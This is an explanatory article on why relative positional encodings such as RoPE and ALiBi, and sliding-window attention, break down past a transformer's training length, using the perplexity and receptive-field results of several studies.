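# Why sliding windows and relative positional encodings fail beyond the training length

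## Attention, positions and the training length

Most current language models are transformers, which are neural networks that process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Developers train these models on segments of text up to a maximum size, the training length L. L was about 2,000 tokens for LLaMA and about 4,000 for its successor, Llama-2, which Meta released in 2023. Developers keep the segments short because the computation needed to process a segment grows with the square of its length. Users often have longer documents, and a model that writes fluent prose up to L can begin to produce nonsense past it.

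Relative positional encodings and sliding windows are not enough to keep a transformer from failing beyond its training length, although both seem as if they should be. Relative encodings represent only the distance between tokens, not their place in the text, and a sliding window lets each token attend only to recent ones. Understanding why neither is enough requires knowing how a transformer processes its tokens.

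### What one attention head computes

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. Attention is the step where tokens exchange information, and the rest of the network processes each token separately.

An attention head starts with one vector per token and multiplies it by three learned matrices. The results are a query q, a key k and a value v. Roughly, the query describes what a token is looking for, the key is what other tokens' queries match against, and the value is the content that a token passes on when there is a match. For token i reading from token j, the head computes

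$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j .$$

The score s is the attention logit, and d_k is the number of coordinates in a key. If those coordinates are independent with variance 1, the dot product has variance d_k, so without the division, heads with a large d_k would produce very large scores. The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output z is the average of the values under those weights.

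Suppose the fourth token of a text has logits 2, 1, 0 and −1 against tokens one to four. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, and they sum to 11.48. Dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If the values were the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40, the output would be about 15.1. Deleting the first token leaves the other logits unchanged, but the remaining exponentials sum to only 4.09, so the weights become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the output rises to 24.2. Every weight depends on all the tokens in the denominator, so removing one with a high logit raises all the other weights.

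The sums stop at token i because a model learning to predict the next token must not be able to read it. Vaswani and colleagues implemented this restriction, called the causal mask, by setting the logits of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights exactly zero.

A real model has many layers, each with many attention heads running in parallel. The original transformer had eight heads in each of six layers. Each layer adds the heads' combined output to the token's vector, processes the result further and passes it to the next layer. From the second layer on, a token's key and value therefore depend on the tokens it attended to in earlier layers.

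The causal mask prevents a new token from changing the vectors of earlier tokens. During generation, software therefore stores the earlier keys and values from every layer in a KV cache and reuses them instead of recomputing them for each new token. The cache grows with every token, and so does the work of producing the next one, because each new query is compared with every stored key.

### Why order must be supplied

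The attention formula depends on token positions only through the mask, so attention without a mask ignores token order. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) gives the theorem that shuffling the input of a transformer with no positional signal produces the same output vectors, shuffled in the same way. Shuffling the tokens shuffles the queries, keys and values alike, so each query is compared with the same keys and gets the same scores. Softmax then gives the same weights, and the weighted average adds the same products in a different order. The same holds in every later layer, because its input is the shuffled output of the layer below.

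The causal mask weakens this result by letting in some information about order, as *Transformer Dissection* (2019) points out. The full stops in "The dog bit the man." and "The man bit the dog." attend to the same tokens in the first layer, so their outputs are identical. But "bit" attends to "dog" in one sentence and "man" in the other, so its output differs, and the second layer can pick up the difference.

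The causal mask gives a transformer some information about token order, but this is a poor substitute for an explicit positional encoding. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* that a masked transformer without positional encoding gives the same output at every position when the text repeats a single token. Throughout training, their models without an encoding also predicted text worse than those with one. Most developers therefore add a positional encoding.

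A positional encoding can be absolute or relative. An absolute encoding marks each token with its index in the text, such as 4,990 or 5,000. A relative encoding makes the attention logit a function w(q, k, d) of the query, the key and the distance d between the two tokens, which is 10 for tokens 4,990 and 5,000. RoPE and ALiBi, the two schemes that matter most in what follows, are both relative.

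A model with a training length of 4,096 never processed index 4,990 or 5,000 in training, but an absolute encoding still has to represent them. A relative encoding seems to have a clear advantage because it uses the distance between them, 10, which occurred thousands of times in every full-length training text. However, longer distances are less common in training. A text of 4,096 tokens contains 4,095 pairs at distance 1 but only one at distance 4,095, and a relative encoding gets no training on greater distances.

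### Three ways to use a window

Sliding-window attention limits each token to the W most recent tokens, including itself, so the sums begin at token i − W + 1 instead of at the first token. The KV cache stops growing at W entries. Information can still travel further than W, because the tokens inside the window have attended to older ones in the layer below. The receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect a prediction through all layers. It is at most roughly W times the number of layers, or about 6,000 tokens with 12 layers and a window of 512. Information from the far end has to pass through several hops of attention, which *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) notes is harder for a model to learn.

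"Sliding window" covers three procedures, and confusing them makes the experimental record look contradictory.

An **imposed window** is one that an engineer adds only at inference to a model trained with full attention, typically by deleting the oldest entry from the KV cache whenever a new one arrives. The model's weights don't change. The remaining keys and values still contain some information about the deleted text, because the model computed them when that text was present.

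A recomputed window discards the cache at every step and feeds the model the last W tokens as if they were the whole text. The oldest token in the window becomes the first token, with nothing before it. As long as W does not exceed the training length L, the model is processing an ordinary input of a familiar length. Tokens before the window cannot influence the output, even indirectly. This method is slower than using a cache because each new token requires on the order of W² comparisons instead of W.

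Developers can build a sliding window into a model by applying it from the start of training, so that the weights adapt to it. *Longformer* (2020), a model for long documents, uses this approach.

### Length generalisation and context extension

A model shows length generalisation if it works well on sequences longer than the training length L without further training on long ones. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) defines a model as generalising up to length T if its prediction error, measured separately at each position, stays at or below a fixed level from some early position up to T. Because this definition covers only prediction, a model could satisfy it and still be unable to recall anything from the first page.

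Context extension means raising the usable length by training further on longer sequences. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), for example, extended the context of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens by training it on another billion tokens of long text (*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*). Gelberg and colleagues, however, use "zero-shot context extension" for cases with no training on long sequences, which is length generalisation in the sense used here.

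Neither achievement guarantees that a model uses a long text well. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, treat that as a separate problem and warn that progress on one problem does not necessarily bring progress on another. Their method aims at stable generation from recent tokens and does not lengthen the usable context.

### Perplexity and the passkey test

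Researchers usually measure prediction by perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

The passkey test measures whether a model can retrieve a fact hidden in a long prompt. In *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers*, Mohtashami and Jaggi (2023) told a model that important information was hidden in irrelevant text. The prompt then repeated sentences such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", with a random number between 1 and 50,000 placed somewhere among them, and ended by asking for the number. They scored the first integer in the model's answer and ran the test 50 times at each length, changing the number and its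 position each time. The original LLaMA succeeded up to slightly more than its training length and then failed completely. Needle-in-a-haystack tests work the same way but hide a sentence instead of a number.

A model can do well on perplexity and badly at retrieving passkeys because most words are easy to predict from the words just before them. In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the probability a model gave each token when it had all the preceding text with the probability when it had only a short stretch, such as the last 64 tokens. In a collection of government reports, the full text made fewer than 10% of tokens much more likely (by a factor of about seven or more). Perplexity averages over all tokens, so these few have little effect on it. If five tokens in a thousand depend on a distant fact, and losing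 that fact makes each of them 3,000 times less likely, the average loss rises by about 0.04 and perplexity by 4%.

Cropping shows most plainly that perplexity can stay flat when a model cannot retrieve information from its whole input. Gelberg and colleagues cut long inputs down to the training length before the model processed them. Perplexity stayed flat, but the model could not find needles in the text that had been removed. *LongHeads* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for a method that lets a Llama-2 model attend only to the first few tokens and a recent window. Its perplexity on books was 6.98 at 4,000 tokens and 7.75 at 32,000, but at the longer length it found about 10% of passkeys.

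Like perplexity, multiple-choice scores can change little when a model's attention window is shortened. In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) limited a range of trained models to a window of 64 tokens, which always included the first four tokens of the text. On average, the models kept 99% of their score over six multiple-choice benchmarks. But on arithmetic word problems, where a model has to write out a solution, one model's score fell from 75.6% to zero. With a window of 256 tokens, a Llama-3.1 model passed one needle test 91.8% of the time in texts of about 500 tokens and 14.6% of the time in texts of about 4,000.

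Studies disagree on how far to distrust perplexity as a measure of long-context ability. Fang and colleagues found almost no correlation between ordinary perplexity and scores on a long-document benchmark across nine models. When they computed perplexity only on the tokens that benefit from long context, the correlation was −0.96, which suggests that the problem is averaging over all tokens rather than perplexity itself. In a controlled study, Lu and colleagues found that among methods that started from the same model and kept full attention, lower perplexity generally went with better results on long tasks. Even so, models with similar perplexity could differ greatly in retrieval. Two of their retrained models had perplexities of 5.79 and 5.85 at 32,000 tokens, and found 83.7% and 42.1% of needles respectively. A third had a worse perplexity, 5.93, and found 69.1%. A model whose perplexity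 explodes has certainly failed, but low perplexity is little evidence that a model can use the start of a long document.

### Why the failure is puzzling

In a model with a relative encoding and a window W shorter than the training length L, every distance that enters a logit occurred in training, and no token attends to more tokens than it did in training. The attention formula doesn't depend on the total length of the text, so the model ought to run indefinitely, losing access to old material but still generating fluent text.

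Relative encoding alone does not let a model work beyond its training length. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *LM-Infinite* that LLaMA, which uses RoPE, had a perplexity on scientific papers of 3.8 at 2,000 tokens, 10,000 at 4,000 and 60,000 at 8,000. Guessing uniformly over its 32,000-token vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000, so at 8,000 tokens the model predicted worse than a uniform guess. One possible cause is the unfamiliar distances between tokens, which a sliding window would remove.

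But a sliding window fails too. Xiao and colleagues ran a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model through a book of 65,000 tokens with a window of 1,024 tokens, a quarter of its training length, and perplexity was 5,158. Recomputing the window at every step worked well on long texts. Both procedures use the same weights and the same recent words, but they differ in whether the window opens with a true first token or with one from the middle of a longer text.

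## 2021–2022: relative encodings and the aim of training short and testing long

Researchers have hoped to train transformers on short texts and run them on long ones since the architecture was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues tried two absolute encodings, a learned table with a vector for each index and a function that computed each vector from sines and cosines of the index. The two performed about equally well, and the team chose the sinusoidal version because they thought it might extrapolate to longer sequences.

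A learned position table cannot extrapolate, since a model trained on 1,024 tokens has no entry for index 1,025. The sinusoidal formula gives a vector for any index, but the network has not been trained on the vectors past the training length L. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) found that the predictions of a 1.3-billion-parameter sinusoidal model got worse with even one token more than L. Its perplexity rose from 9.15 at its training length of 1,024 to 48.85 at twice that length.

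In *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly a model's prediction at the end of a 2,048-token text depended on each earlier token. In a model with sinusoidal position encodings trained on 512 tokens, the influence jumped at the 512th token, and in one trained on 128 tokens it jumped at the 128th. They concluded that the models had overfitted to the position indices used in training.

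### From indices to distances

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, ran into a different problem with indices. Their model processes a text in segments and keeps the vectors from the previous segment, so that tokens in the new one can attend to them. If every segment numbers its tokens from 1, the fifth token of the old segment and the fifth of the new one carry the same positional vector, and the model cannot tell which is nearer. Dai and colleagues therefore encoded the distance d = i − j between the query's position i and the key's position j. Leaving out the usual scaling, their attention logit is

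$$s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot r_d + u \cdot k_j + v \cdot r_d .$$

Here r_d is a learned transformation of the sinusoidal vector for distance d, and u and v are learned vectors that all positions share. In order, the terms score the match in content, the match between this query and distance d, a general bias toward certain tokens, and a general bias toward certain distances.

The formula gives an r for any distance, so Dai and colleagues could lengthen the attention span at test time. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they trained with a span of 384 tokens, evaluated with 1,600, and reached a perplexity of 18.3, compared with the previous best of 20.5. Most of that gain came from other parts of the design. In a smaller model, extending the span from its training value to 640 tokens lowered perplexity only from 23.43 to 23.09. An older relative encoding by Shaw,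 Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018) learns a vector for each distance up to a limit and reuses the last one beyond it. This encoding gained nothing from a longer span.

Google's T5 model (Raffel and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler scheme, now known as the T5 bias. It adds one learned number to each logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + b_{\mathrm{bucket}(i-j)} .$$

Each short distance has its own trained number b. Longer distances are grouped into buckets that widen roughly logarithmically, with one b per bucket, and the last bucket covers all distances beyond a certain point. As long as that bucket begins below the training length L, even a distance that never occurred in training receives a trained b. Raffel and colleagues suggested that this might let a model extrapolate but reported no test of it.

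### RoPE: position as rotation

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE, which rotates the query and key vectors, each according to its own position, so that position affects their dot product only through the distance between them.

Take a query and a key with two coordinates each. RoPE rotates the query at position i by the angle iθ and the key at position j by jθ, using the matrix

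$$R(\alpha) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha \end{pmatrix}.$$

Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, and successive rotations add their angles. The dot product of the rotated vectors is therefore

$$(R(i\theta)q) \cdot (R(j\theta)k) = q^{\top} R(i\theta)^{\top} R(j\theta)\, k = q^{\top} R\big((j-i)\theta\big)\, k = |q||k| \cos(\varphi + d\theta),$$

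where φ is the angle of q minus the angle of k before any rotation. The positions i and j have dropped out, leaving only d.

Suppose q = (2, 1), k = (1, 2) and θ = 0.1 radians per token. Without rotation, the dot product is 4. With the query at position 10 and the key at position 7, the angles are 1.0 and 0.7 radians, and the rotated vectors are (0.239, 2.223) and (−0.524, 2.174), with a dot product of 4.71. If both tokens move 1,000 places further into the text, the angles become 101.0 and 100.7 radians and the vectors become (1.332, 1.796) and (0.649, 2.140), but the dot product is still 4.71.

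For this pair the dot product is 5 cos(0.1d − 0.64), which rises and falls as d grows. At distance 38 it is −5.00, and at distance 66 it is back up to 4.74, almost the same as at distance 3. A single pair of coordinates therefore can't distinguish distances that lie about 63 tokens apart. RoPE solves this by dividing the d_k coordinates of a real query or key into d_k/2 pairs and rotating each at its own speed:

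$$\theta_r = 10000^{-2(r-1)/d_k}, \qquad r = 1, \ldots, d_k/2 .$$

With 128 coordinates, the first pair turns by one radian per token and completes a circle in about six tokens, while the last and slowest pair takes about 54,000. These figures use a base of 10,000, and a larger base would make the slow pairs even slower. Over a training text of 4,096 tokens, the slowest pair turns only about 27 degrees, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training.

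The logit adds up the contributions of all the pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{r} |q_r||k_r| \cos(\varphi_r + d\,\theta_r).$$

RoPE has no learned parameters. It rotates the queries and keys in every layer, changing only their direction, and leaves the values unchanged.

Su and colleagues also argued that RoPE makes distant tokens count for less. They derived an upper bound on the size of the sum, and their plot shows the bound declining over distances up to about 250. But this limits only how large a logit can get, so an individual logit can still rise with distance, as the one in the example does between 38 and 66.

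RoPE did very well within the training length. *Rotary Embeddings* (2021), a post by the open research group EleutherAI, compared it with a learned absolute encoding and the T5 bias in otherwise matching models. Early in training, models with about 1.4 billion parameters had a perplexity of 9.39 with the learned encoding, 9.23 with the T5 bias and 8.78 with RoPE. None of the group's comparisons tested sequences longer than the training length.

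### ALiBi: a penalty for distance

Press and colleagues made length generalisation their main goal. Their encoding, ALiBi, adds nothing to the token vectors and rotates nothing. It subtracts a penalty from each logit:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} - m\,(i-j).$$

The slope m is a constant that differs from head to head. With eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With n heads they form a geometric sequence that starts at 2^(−8/n) and uses the same number as its ratio. The two extreme heads of an eight-head model apply these penalties:

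| Slope | Distance 10 | Distance 1,000 | Distance 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (steepest) | 5 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1/256 (shallowest) | 0.04 | 3.9 | 15.6 |

Subtracting a penalty p multiplies the token's exponential in the softmax by e^(−p). In the steepest head, a token 10 places back keeps 0.7% of the exponential it would have at distance zero. In the shallowest head, a token 1,000 places back keeps 2%, and one 4,000 places back keeps about one six-millionth. A distant token can still get more attention than nearer ones, but only if its content score exceeds theirs by more than the difference in penalties. This is why Chi and colleagues describe ALiBi as close to a sliding window.

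Press and colleagues chose the slopes after trying about ten sets by hand. The sets that worked best had slopes between 0 and 1, clustered towards 0. Models that learned their own slopes did not extrapolate strongly.

They tested ALiBi on WikiText-103 with a 16-layer, eight-head model of 247 million parameters, changing only the encoding and the training length. They cut the evaluation text into consecutive pieces and scored each piece separately. These are the perplexities of the models trained on 1,024 tokens:

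| Encoding | 1,024 | 2,024 | 4,024 | 8,024 | 16,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinusoidal | 19.34 | 51.09 | 144.00 | 284.88 | 453.32 |
| RoPE | 19.33 | 31.17 | 44.30 | 64.91 | 106.99 |
| T5 bias | 18.80 | 18.34 | 19.44 | 25.79 | out of memory |
| ALiBi | 18.66 | 18.05 | 17.95 | 17.96 | 17.98 |

All the models with relative encodings did better than the sinusoidal one on long texts, but by very different amounts. Although RoPE's logits depend only on distance, its perplexity rose by more than half at twice the training length. Training on longer texts helped. When the RoPE model was trained on 3,072 tokens, its perplexity rose only from 18.57 to 19.50 at about twice that length, but reached 34.51 at 16,072 tokens. The T5 bias worked well up to about twice the training length and then deteriorated. It also halved training speed, which cancels the time saved by training on short texts, although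 Press and colleagues cite another group that measured a slowdown of only 8.7% with different software and hardware.

ALiBi's perplexity stayed flat up to almost 16 times the training length, and the method did not slow the model down. An ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens had a perplexity of 18.40 on sequences of 3,072 tokens, slightly better than the sinusoidal model trained on 3,072. The ALiBi model also trained 1.84 times as fast.

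ALiBi's advantage shrank in larger models. Press and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 461 gigabytes of text, comparing ALiBi only with the sinusoidal encoding. Given equal training time, ALiBi trained on 1,024 tokens had a perplexity of 8.92 at 2,048 tokens, against 9.01 for a sinusoidal model trained on 2,048. Given an equal number of training updates, the sinusoidal model did better, at 8.83. So at this size, ALiBi's benefit was that it took less compute to train for nearly the same quality. Its perplexity was lowest at about twice L and remained good up to 10,000 tokens.

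### Where the improvement past L came from

ALiBi's perplexity improves on longer pieces, which seems to suggest that the model uses the extra text. Press and colleagues checked this, and the result was less favorable to ALiBi than their main results.

Cutting a text into separate pieces makes the first words of each piece harder to predict, because the model has almost no context for them. With pieces of 1,000 tokens, 10% of predictions have at most 100 tokens of context, compared with 5% for pieces of 2,000 tokens. Average perplexity therefore falls with longer pieces even if the model uses only the last few hundred tokens.

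To remove this effect, they evaluated with a recomputed window, which gives every prediction a full window of context. The ALiBi model trained on 512 tokens then scored 17.98 with a window of 512 and 18.30 with a window of 3,072, so it did slightly worse with six times as much text. The additional text seems to contain useful information, because an ALiBi model trained on 3,072 tokens scored 16.96 with the 3,072 window. The T5 model trained on 512 tokens went from 17.92 to 30.77 when the window grew from 512 to 3,072.

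Press and colleagues concluded that, even on longer inputs, ALiBi might not be using more context than it was trained on. Their results showed that its predictions generalised to longer inputs, but gave no sign that the model could use text further back than that.

### XPos: rotation with decay, and a window at test time

In *A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2022) aimed to combine RoPE's quality on short texts with ALiBi's stability on long ones. They attributed RoPE's failure to the oscillation shown in the two-coordinate example. Once a pair of coordinates has turned through more than half a circle, a greater distance can mean a higher score. Even when they averaged over all pairs, the expected score still rose and fell at long range.

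Their encoding, XPos, keeps the rotation and adds a decay. It multiplies the r-th pair of the query by ζ_r^i and the r-th pair of the key by ζ_r^(−j), where ζ_r lies between 0 and 1. The product contains ζ_r^(i−j), so the score still depends only on distance:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{r} \zeta_r^{\,d}\, |q_r||k_r| \cos(\varphi_r + d\,\theta_r).$$

Fast-turning pairs get a small ζ and fade quickly with distance, while slow pairs get a ζ near 1 and still contribute at long range. If the pair in the earlier example had ζ = 0.99, its dot product would be 4.57 at distance 3 and 2.44 at distance 66, so the two distances would no longer be easy to confuse.

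ALiBi's penalty pushes the logits of distant tokens towards minus infinity, and so their weights towards zero. XPos's decay instead shrinks each fading pair's contribution to the logit towards zero. A token with a logit of zero still adds e^0 = 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so thousands of such tokens in a long text can draw a lot of attention away from the recent ones.

Sun and colleagues added a window partly for this reason. They trained with ordinary full attention on 1,024 tokens. At test time they divided longer texts into blocks of 512 and let each token attend only to its own block and the one before, reusing stored keys and values. Each token attends to between 513 and 1,024 tokens, counting itself, so no distance exceeds those seen in training. In the terms used earlier, this is an imposed window that moves in steps of 512.

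They trained 24-layer models from scratch with each encoding and measured perplexity on the first 4,000 or so tokens of scientific papers:

| Encoding | 1,024 | 2,048, full attention | 4,096, full attention | 2,048, block window | 4,096, block window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 25.52 | 73.6 | 294.45 | 25.57 | 25.65 |
| ALiBi | 24.99 | 23.14 | 24.26 | 24.6 | 25.37 |
| XPos | 23.31 | 22.56 | 28.43 | 21.6 | 20.73 |

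XPos with the window was the only combination that kept improving up to 4,096 tokens, but the main comparison in Sun and colleagues' paper exaggerates its lead. They write that they used the window with every encoding at 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, yet the perplexities they compare with XPos, such as 294.45 for RoPE, match their own results without it. With the window, RoPE scored 25.65 at 4,096 tokens, so the window accounts for nearly all of the gap. The decay in XPos made a smaller difference of about five points at that length and two at 1,024.

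XPos's falling perplexity also does not show that it used distant text. When text is split into separate pieces of 1,024 tokens, half of all predictions have fewer than about 512 tokens of context. With the block window and a text of 4,096 tokens, only the first eighth do. A model that used nothing beyond its window could improve for this reason alone. Sun and colleagues did not repeat the control that Press and colleagues used on ALiBi.

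To explain the results, Sun and colleagues proposed a measure they call attention resolution. If s[n] is the average logit at distance n, it is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{n} e^{s[n]}\left(e^{s[n]} - e^{s[n+1]}\right)}{\left(\sum_{n} e^{s[n]}\right)^2},$$

which is high when nearer tokens consistently score higher than farther ones. Going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, RoPE's resolution dropped from 0.91 to 0.08, while ALiBi's rose from 0.81 to 0.88. XPos went from 0.98 to 0.54 without the window and to 1.08 with it. The measure separates RoPE's collapse from the stable cases, but it ranks models poorly within the training length, where ALiBi had the lowest resolution of the relative encodings and a better perplexity than RoPE.

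They also removed the rotation and kept only the decay, which represents order poorly on its own. Perplexity on validation text of about 1,000 tokens rose from 17.54 to 33.68, while plain RoPE scored 17.74.

### What researchers believed at the end of 2022

Chi and colleagues reported that the design of the positional encoding was widely believed to be the key to length generalisation. Press and colleagues had attributed the failure past L to the encoding and shown that changing it was enough to keep perplexity stable. BLOOM, a large open language model released in 2022, used ALiBi. Sun and colleagues called the encoding a crucial component but not the only one.

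The experiments behind this belief measured perplexity, mostly in models of a few hundred million parameters. XPos had been tested at four times its training length L, and ALiBi at about 30 times L in the smallest setting and about 10 times L at 1.3 billion parameters. None of these experiments tested whether a model could find a particular fact early in a long text.

Most later developers chose RoPE, which had the best record on short texts. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Real* that it has since become a standard in large language models. But in both sets of experiments, RoPE had been the worst of the relative encodings past the training length unless a window limited the distances it covered.

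With the window, RoPE's perplexity was almost the same at 4,096 tokens as at 1,024, whereas the much larger Llama-2 model failed badly when Xiao and colleagues later imposed a window on it. Sun and colleagues noticed a possible source of trouble. The window keeps every distance within the range seen in training, but the vectors passed from layer to layer no longer have the same distribution as in training, because each layer's input depends on the windowed attention in the layer below.

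## 2022: why stacked windows can fail past the training length

Sun and colleagues' window limited how far back a token could attend within one layer, but information can still travel further through several layers. In 2022, Chi and colleagues showed that this can break a model past its training length even if it was trained with the window.

### How far information can travel

Suppose each token attends to the W most recent tokens, including itself. After the first layer, a token's vector depends on input up to W − 1 tokens back. In the second layer, the token attends to first-layer vectors, the oldest of which depends on input another W − 1 tokens back. Each further layer adds W − 1 tokens, so R layers reach R(W − 1) tokens back, as DeLise and Cromelin (2026) derive in *Thinking Outside the Box*. Chi and colleagues round this to WR and call it the theoretical receptive field.

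With 12 layers and a window of 40 tokens, each prediction can draw on the current token and the 468 before it. A model trained on 512 tokens has therefore already made predictions from a full 469 tokens. In a longer text, each prediction is the same function of only the last 469 tokens, so perplexity has to stay flat.

With a window of 100, the reach is 1,188 tokens, more than twice the training length. Six layers reach back 594 tokens, so from the sixth layer up, every vector in a training text can carry information from the first tokens. Those tokens are unusual because they have few or no predecessors to attend to. Past position 1,189 of a longer text, no vector can depend on them. The upper layers then receive vectors built entirely from full windows, which they never did in training.

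### Windows from 40 to 320 tokens

To see whether this matters, Chi and colleagues trained 12-layer models of 162 million parameters, each with a different window size, on texts of 512 tokens. They used two datasets, scientific papers from ArXiv and web pages from OpenWebText2.

To avoid the distortion that comes from cutting a text into pieces, they took 1,000 text segments and scored only the last token of each, varying how many preceding tokens the model received. The targets are the same 1,000 tokens at every length, so a change in perplexity can only come from the extra context. However, each perplexity is based on only 1,000 predictions. When they trained the same ALiBi model with five random seeds, its ArXiv perplexity at 512 tokens was 5.25 ± 0.33, so differences of a few tenths between separately trained models mean little.

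These are the ArXiv results for the windowed models:

| Window W | 12 × W | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 480 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
| 80 | 960 | 7.28 | 7.29 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 7.04 | 7.02 | 7.03 | 7.02 |
| 120 | 1,440 | 6.77 | 8.90 | 8.90 | 8.90 |
| 160 | 1,920 | 6.41 | 67.4 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 320 | 3,840 | 6.04 | 178 | 202 | 202 |

Perplexity stayed flat at 16 times the training length with windows up to 100, but windows of 160 and 320 failed at twice the training length. On web pages, performance also broke down above a window of 100, and more sharply. At 1,024 tokens, perplexity was 23.2 with a window of 100 and 137 with a window of 120.

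No query in these models attended to a key more than 319 tokens away, and no softmax covered more than 320 tokens. Those distances and softmax sizes all occurred in training, so neither unfamiliar distances nor an overcrowded softmax can explain the collapse. On ArXiv, perplexity at 512 tokens fell steadily as the window widened, so the models that stayed stable on longer texts predicted worst on short ones. The trend on web pages was similar, except that the window of 120 scored 24.0, worse than the 23.1 of the window of 100.

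The window of 100 is the surprising case because nothing went wrong, even though 12 × 100 is far more than 512. Chi and colleagues reasoned that the model must be using much less text than it could.

### The empirical receptive field

They measured how much text a model uses with gradients. The gradient g_m of a prediction with respect to the input vector of token m is large if a slight change to that vector would change the prediction a lot. Dividing its length by the total over all n input tokens gives the token's share of the influence, and adding up the shares of the k most recent tokens gives a cumulative measure:

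$$s_m = \frac{\lVert g_m \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad c(k) = \sum_{m=n-k+1}^{n} s_m .$$

The empirical receptive field is the smallest k for which c(k) exceeds 0.99. If the gradients of the last four tokens, starting from the most recent, had lengths 8, 1, 0.95 and 0.05, the cumulative shares would be 0.8, 0.9, 0.995 and 1, and the field would be three tokens.

Chi and colleagues measured the receptive field on texts of 2,048 tokens. For windows of 40, 80 and 100, it was below 512 tokens, so the training texts had covered it. For windows of 120, 160 and 320, it was 768, 1,024 and 1,536 tokens. This split matches the perplexities exactly. A window of 100 works because almost all the influence on a prediction comes from the last 512 tokens, although the layers could in principle pass on information from further back.

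If the models failed because their training texts were too short to cover the empirical field, training on longer texts should fix them. Chi and colleagues retrained the model with a window of 160 on 1,024 tokens, the size of its empirical field. At 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, its perplexity fell from 67.5 to 6.2 on ArXiv and from 236 to 19.9 on web pages. Its theoretical field is 1,920 tokens, still well beyond the new training length, so covering the empirical field was enough.

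The evidence for the rule is good but incomplete. The fields were measured at 2,048 tokens, where the wide-window models were already failing, so a large field may partly be a symptom of the failure. Training on longer texts would also help with many other length-related problems. And the windowed models had no positional term in their attention formula besides the mask, which may have made them depend more on the start of the text than a model with RoPE would. Sun and colleagues applied a window at test time to a 24-layer RoPE model whose theoretical field was many times its training length of 1,024 tokens, but its perplexity hardly changed at 4,096 tokens. That fits the rule only if the model's empirical field, which nobody measured, was small.

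### ALiBi as a soft window

Chi and colleagues tested their reading of ALiBi as a kind of sliding window by changing the slopes of its distance penalties.

One experiment used the same slope for all 12 heads. The second column of the table below, calculated from ALiBi's formula, shows how far back a token must be for the penalty to cut its exponential in the softmax to 1% of its value without the penalty. The perplexities are for ArXiv.

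| Slope | Distance for 1% | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9.45 | 9.20 | 9.21 |
| 1/4 | 18 | 6.65 | 7.01 | 7.08 |
| 1/16 | 74 | 5.85 | 8.66 | 8.66 |
| 1/64 | 295 | 5.60 | 25.4 | 31.8 |
| 1/256 | 1,179 | 5.70 | 55.4 | 96.0 |
| ALiBi's usual mix | 7 to 1,179 | 5.57 | 5.64 | 5.95 |

The pattern is the same as with hard windows. Steep slopes give stable but poor predictions, and shallow ones give good predictions that become much worse on longer texts.

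In another experiment they kept the slopes different from head to head but made all of them steeper or shallower by the same factor. Perplexity rose from 5.76 at 512 tokens to 7.15 on everything longer with slopes eight times steeper, from 5.63 to 6.94 with slopes 16 times shallower, and from 5.70 to 96.0 with slopes 64 times shallower. So having a variety of slopes does not by itself protect a model. The models with slopes 64 and 256 times shallower have exactly the same perplexities, at every length and on both datasets, as the model with a slope of 1/256 in every head. Three separately trained models would hardly agree so closely, so those columns may be mislabeled, but the trend is visible without them.

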